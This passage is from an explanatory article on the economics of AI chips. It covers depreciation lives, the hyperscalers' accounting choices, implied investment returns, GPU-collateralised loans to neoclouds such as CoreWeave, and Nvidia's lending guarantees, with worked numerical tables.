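| 8 | 100 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0 |

In year 3, annual depreciation over a six-year life is less than a third of what the company spends. It then more than triples over the next five years, although spending stays flat. The choice of useful life makes the most difference in years 4 and 5 and none by year 8. If the company depreciates its servers over six years but scraps them after three, it also has to write off half of their cost at that point.

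### The dispute over accounting lives

Until about 2020, large technology companies commonly spread the cost of servers over three or four years. They then moved towards six because computing seemed to be advancing more slowly and they had learned to keep equipment running longer, according to a Bloomberg column on Advisor Perspectives. In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry called this lengthening "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

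If chips last three years, that total now looks low. If the four hyperscalers divide their 2026 spending as Alphabet does, about $475 billion of it will go into servers and networking. Spreading the cost of those purchases alone over three years rather than six would add almost $200 billion of depreciation by the end of 2028.

Companies disagree on the useful life of their equipment. In early 2025 Amazon cut its estimate for some equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development. In the same reporting season Meta lengthened its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half years, which added nearly $2 billion to its net income over nine months. The table applies several companies' estimates to the $42,000 chip from Nvidia's rack.

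| Company | Accounting life | Yearly charge |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, CoreWeave | 6 years | $7,000 |
| Meta, most servers | 5.5 years | $7,600 |
| Amazon, some servers | 5 years | $8,400 |
| Nebius, a neocloud | 4 years | $10,500 |

Alphabet still used a six-year useful life in October 2026, and Microsoft's change that year applied to buildings. The choice of useful life matters most to neoclouds, which have no other business to absorb the cost. CFi.CN's *Neocloud高杠杆扩张期 靠长协与GPU抵押续命* (2026) summarises a broker's report that puts neoclouds' depreciation at about half of revenue and their interest at a fifth. If a neocloud with those ratios switched from six years to Nebius's four, its depreciation would rise to about three quarters of revenue, leaving about 5% after interest to run the business.

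Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, rejects the accusation of fraud. An accounting life is the time a company expects to use its equipment, so two companies can honestly choose different lives for the same chip. Companies also subtract the expected resale value before they spread the cost. A company that buys servers for $100 billion and plans to sell them for $50 billion after three years records $16.7 billion of depreciation a year, the same as one that plans to scrap them after six years. Cooper adds that managers who choose an unrealistic life must eventually explain the losses to investors. Amazon, for example, took charges of about $920 million on equipment that it retired early.

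Cooper is right that different useful lives prove nothing by themselves. But almost every change to these estimates before 2025 raised profits, and the losses from an optimistic estimate appear years later, perhaps under different managers. He acknowledges that companies may leave such losses out of the adjusted profits they present to investors.

Cooper thinks accounting rules are the larger problem. International standards require a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset over its own life, but American rules don't. Suppose $60 of a $100 server is chips that last four years and $40 is other equipment that lasts nine. The average life, weighted by cost, is six years, so a company that treats the server as one asset records $16.70 of depreciation a year. Depreciating the two parts separately would give $19.40 a year for the first four years and $4.40 a year for the next five.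 Using a six-year life can therefore overstate early profits even when the average is correct.

His other complaint is about changes to an asset's estimated life, which affect only future charges. If a company depreciates a $100 server over four years, it has $50 left to charge after two. If it then extends the life to six years, it spreads that $50 over the remaining four and charges $12.50 a year, less than the $16.67 it would have charged had it assumed six years from the start. A company that instead shortens the life from six years to four after two years has to charge about $33 a year for the remaining two, compared with $25 a year had it assumed four from the start. Investors who compare one year's profit with the next can mistake either change for a change in the business.

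### What a working old chip doesn't prove

Rajgopal separates three questions that people in this dispute tend to merge: whether a company depreciates its assets too slowly, how much it must spend to keep up, and whether the investment earns more than the money costs. To see how much an outsider could learn, he estimated Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data. He chose Meta because its figures are easier to interpret, since it doesn't rent computing power to outsiders, and because it has disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals have. He put his assumptions in a public spreadsheet and wants Meta to give investors a table of its fleet that they can audit.

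The fact that old chips still work isn't enough to judge their cost or return. Suppose a chip costs $40,000, runs for six years as its owner expected, and brings in $15,000, $10,000, $7,000, $4,000, $2,000 and $1,000 in successive years, after running costs. If the owner spreads the purchase cost equally over the six years, it reports a profit of $12,000 over the first three years and a loss of $13,000 over the last three. The chip loses $1,000 in total, before counting any return on the money invested.

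American accounting rules should catch some of this earlier. If a company expects equipment to bring in less cash than its book value, it must write the equipment down to what a buyer would pay. After three years this chip has a book value of $20,000 and will bring in only $7,000 more, so it fails the test. But companies usually test groups of assets together, and a group that includes newer, more profitable chips may pass. The test also counts a dollar due in three years as a full dollar. A chip with a book value of $20,000 that will bring in $7,000 a year for three years passes because the total is $21,000, although that cash is worth only about $17,400 today to an investor who wants a 10% annual return.

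Rajgopal uses Warren Buffett's idea of maintenance spending, which is what a business must spend to hold its sales volume and competitive position. For a company in an AI race, this spending can exceed depreciation even if all its old chips still work.

### Cash leaves first

Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus what it spends on long-lived assets, so it doesn't depend on the accounting lives of those assets. If the invented company in the first table generates $90 billion a year before buying servers and uses a six-year life, it reports a profit of about $61 billion in year 3, but its free cash flow is −$10 billion. Its profit doesn't fall to −$10 billion until year 8. Free cash flow can therefore give five years' warning of a loss, but it would be a false alarm if the new servers brought in more revenue in the meantime.

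*AI's payback math* (Chang, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow over the previous 12 months turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time since 2023. Amazon is therefore investing more than its business brings in. But most of its AI equipment is too new to replace, so the shortfall isn't evidence that replacement is using up the money.

Assuming all four hyperscalers divide their spending as Alphabet does, a rough estimate is that they will have bought about $900 billion of servers and networking equipment between 2024 and 2026. Replacing it at the original price would cost about $150 billion a year over six years or $300 billion a year over three. Those costs would halve if a dollar bought twice as much computing by the time the equipment is replaced. Even $300 billion is well under half of what the companies are spending in 2026, so they could cut their budgets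 sharply and still maintain the equipment they have, though they might lose customers.

When a developer rents much of its computing, as Anthropic does, the rent reduces profit straight away instead of over six years, and the obligation to keep renting is harder to see. Wachter and Wachter (2026) point out in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that CoreWeave's contracts count as services rather than leases. A customer with such a contract can owe years of payments without showing them as debt.

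Anthropic has committed to five gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, and OpenAI has committed to two. Wachter and Wachter use a figure of $12.5 billion per gigawatt, which would put Anthropic's commitment at more than $60 billion of equipment. They also cite an estimate that would put it at up to $200 billion.

Renting protects a developer from obsolescence only if the contract is short. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say AI startups are quietly trying to rent out capacity they have already committed to pay for.

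### How large a boom the spending implies

Wachter and Wachter use spending by the four hyperscalers and Oracle to infer the profits that these companies must expect. They assume that the companies invest until the last dollar just earns its required return, so the amount spent implies how much more productive managers think AI has become.

The calculation starts from the $155 billion that the companies spent in 2022. If equipment lasts about four years and that spending only replaced what wore out or became obsolete, they owned $620 billion of capital. Wachter and Wachter then suppose that productivity in the AI sector jumps by a factor *x* before 2024. The ideal amount of capital rises by the same factor. In the model, companies build it all in the first year and replace a quarter of it in each of the next three:

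spending from 2024 to 2027 = *K*(*δ* + *x* − 1 + 3*δx*)

Here *K* is the $620 billion and *δ* is the yearly depreciation rate, 25%. The companies' actual and projected spending totals $2,452 billion, which gives an *x* of about 2.7. About $1,050 billion of that expands the stock, and the other $1,400 billion offsets depreciation. The exact split depends on the unrealistic assumption that all the expansion happens in the first year, but even when the model assumes a boom, more than half of the money goes to replacement.

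The authors also assume that the companies need a 15% return, but this doesn't affect the result, because the same rate applies before and after the jump. The life of the equipment has a moderate effect, as *x* would be 2.3 with a six-year life and 3.0 with a three-year life. The weakest input is the $1,090 billion for 2027, which is the authors' estimate. If spending stayed at the 2026 level of $755 billion, *x* would be 2.4.

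Growth by a factor of 2.7 is a lot to expect, because it would raise the AI sector's yearly output from $870 billion before the boom to about $2.3 trillion at the end of 2027. Wachter and Wachter then add a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. The extra GDP growth by 2030 ranges from 5 to 58 percentage points, depending on how many jumps occur. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty, so the odds of each outcome are an assumption.

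None of this is evidence that the profits will come. If managers had spent the same $2,452 billion by mistake, the formula would still give 2.7. Wachter and Wachter say they measure the boom managers believe in, and they name two ways that belief could be wrong. Managers may be too optimistic about the technology, as they were about fibre in the late 1990s, or each company may be building for market share that the others also expect to win. The implied jump, calculated separately for each company, is 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle, and the market may not be large enough to meet every company's expectations.

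### Loans against chips

Companies that can't pay for chips out of their own cash have to borrow. Morgan Stanley expects nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt worldwide in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total, according to *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026).

CoreWeave arranged the first multibillion-dollar loan against AI chips in August 2023. It put its H100s and the contracts to rent them out into a separate company, which borrowed $2.3 billion, or about 70 cents for each dollar of equipment, according to Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026). The customers' payments go towards the loan, and the lenders can take the chips if the payments stop. Later loans follow the same pattern. Borrowers usually repay the whole amount in instalments, because lenders worry most about what the chips will be worth when the loan ends, according to the credit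 news service 9fin.

The interest rate CoreWeave pays depends mostly on who its customer is. The table shows the margin over SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight dollar loans. The first margin is an estimate.

| CoreWeave's debt | What stands behind it | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 loan | Chips and customer contracts, with no precedent | 6 to 8.7 points |
| March 2026 loan | Chips and a contract with Meta | 2.25 points |
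| Later 2026 loan | Chips and contracts with two weaker customers | 4.5 points |
| Latest loan | Chips, three-year contracts and CoreWeave's own guarantee | 5.5 points |
| Unsecured bonds, July 2026 | CoreWeave alone | About 6 points |

The margin doubles when weaker customers replace Meta, even though the hardware is broadly the same. Data Gravity also searched the latest loan agreement for terms such as "appraisal" and "loan-to-value", which would tie the loan to the chips' market value, and found none. If chip prices fall, the lenders can't demand extra collateral. That spares CoreWeave from having to sell chips in a falling market, but leaves the lenders relying on the contracts.

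The share of the equipment's value that lenders advance has changed less than the interest rate. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) puts it at 70 to 80% in July 2026. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives 70% for CoreWeave's latest loan, and repayment periods of 4.5 to 4.75 years for loans of this kind. Those periods are shorter than the six-year equipment life in CoreWeave's accounts but longer than the three years Brightman gives a chip.

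### One loan and a fall in rents

Suppose a lender lends 70% of the price of a $42,000 chip, or $29,400, at 8% interest. The borrower repays it in nine equal half-yearly instalments, which come to about $7,900 a year. The next table compares the remaining debt with the chip's value if that value falls by 30% or 40% each year.

| After | Still owed | Chip's value, losing 30% a year | Chip's value, losing 40% a year |
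|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $23,700 | $29,400 | $25,200 |
| 2 years | $17,600 | $20,600 | $15,100 |
| 3 years | $11,000 | $14,400 | $9,100 |
| 4 years | $3,800 | $10,100 | $5,400 |

The investment writer Patrick Feeley argues in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (2026) that chips pledged as collateral lose value faster than borrowers repay the loans. On these terms, he is right if chips lose more than about 35% of their value a year. He cites a 57% fall in the H100's short-term rent between late 2023 and October 2025, which is about 34% a year. A chip's value usually falls faster than its rent, so loans from that period may well have exceeded the value of the chips for a time. Rents then rose in 2026, which helped the lenders.

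A shortfall does no harm while the customer keeps paying. Suppose the customer fails after two years and the lender has to find a new one. The chip now earns the market rent 70% of the time and costs $6,000 a year to operate and house, close to CoreWeave's ratio. The lender can keep renting it out or sell it to a buyer who expects four more years at the same rent and wants a 10% return. The last three columns show how much the lender loses in a sale, depending on how much of the original price it lent.

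| Market rent per hour | Cash per year | Sale price | Loss, 50% loan | Loss, 70% loan | Loss, 80% loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.35 | $8,400 | $26,700 | None | None | None |
| $1.70 | $4,400 | $14,000 | None | $3,600 | $6,100 |
| $1.40 | $2,600 | $8,200 | $4,400 | $9,400 | $11,900 |
| $1.00 | $100 | $400 | $12,200 | $17,200 | $19,700 |

At $2.35 an hour, the H100's contract rent in March 2026, the chip earns enough to cover the $7,900 of instalments, and the lender is safe. At $1.70, the low of October 2025, it doesn't, and the lender loses a fifth of what it is owed on a 70% loan. A 50% loan protects the lender at $1.70 but not at $1. The lender would also be safer if the customer failed a year later, because selling the chip when rent was $1.70 would repay almost exactly the $11,000 still owed on the 70% loan.

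A forced sale could bring in less. Data Gravity cites estimates that a cluster two or three years old fetches 50 to 70% of its original price if sold while running, but perhaps 30 to 50% if the seller has to dismantle it. At 30%, the chip would bring in $12,600, which is $5,000 short after two years. These estimates are based on little data. The broadest public record of used-chip sales covers 10,911 units worth $26.3 million over three years, far less than a single large loan. Lenders can also keep a cluster intact. McNulty describes a $5 billion loan to the AI developer xAI that lets the lenders take over its computing cluster outside Memphis and rent it to other companies until they are repaid.

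### Who carries the risk

Nvidia has started to reassure lenders with guarantees. In the scheme that Nishball and colleagues describe, Nvidia promises to rent a neocloud's chips for six years at agreed prices if nobody else will. In return, it takes a share of any rent above those prices. In one example, a customer pays $6.75 an hour in the first year and Nvidia's guaranteed price is $3.68. Nvidia takes 40% of the difference, or $1.23, and the neocloud keeps $5.52.

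Nvidia's guarantee protects the neocloud's lenders much better than its owners. If Nvidia has to step in, the neocloud can still pay its lenders, but it earns a return of about zero or slightly less. Banks want the guaranteed income to be at least 1.3 times the loan payments, especially in the early years. The guarantee is most likely to cost Nvidia money when demand for its chips is weak, which is when Nvidia can least afford to pay.

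Other guarantees cover less. In August 2026 Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion on data centres in Ohio for OpenAI. Data Gravity read the agreement and found that it covers the buildings, power and transmission but not the chips. Nvidia's $500 billion financing plan includes a 25% guarantee. *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026), a Reuters report in Gulf Times, quotes bankers and investors who think this is too small and want broader guarantees or contracts with financially strong customers. For the chip in the example, 25% is $10,500. Even if lenders could claim it at any time, it would not be enough to repay the remaining loan until after the third year.

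Leases move the debt to another company without removing the risk. One financing vehicle set out to raise about $20 billion, including up to $2 billion from Nvidia, to buy chips and lease them to xAI, so the chips would not appear as xAI's assets. A building lease can also outlast the chips inside. The bitcoin miner TeraWulf signed ten-year agreements to house computers for the cloud company Fluidstack, and Google guaranteed $1.8 billion of the payments. Over those ten years, Fluidstack or its customers will probably have to buy at least one more set of chips to keep the site earning enough to pay the rent.

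Borrowers without strong customers or guarantees pay much higher interest rates. Nishball and colleagues calculate that raising a neocloud's interest rate from 5.6% to 10% cuts its pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. In October 2026, Minevich reports, the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 passed 16%, and Reuters put the chance of default within five years at nearly 63%. The true chance is probably lower, because such estimates usually come from market prices, which include a reward for bearing risk. Elon Musk said that month that lenders had almost entirely stopped financing companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue. His company SpaceX competes with those companies for chips and money. Several of them did borrow in 2026, though mostly with the backing of a strong customer.

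The contracts that customers signed in 2023 and 2024 start to expire in 2027. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply, so owners may have to renew the contracts in a weaker market. On the terms in the example, a lender in 2027 will still be owed just over a third of a loan made in 2024 and about four fifths of one made in 2026.
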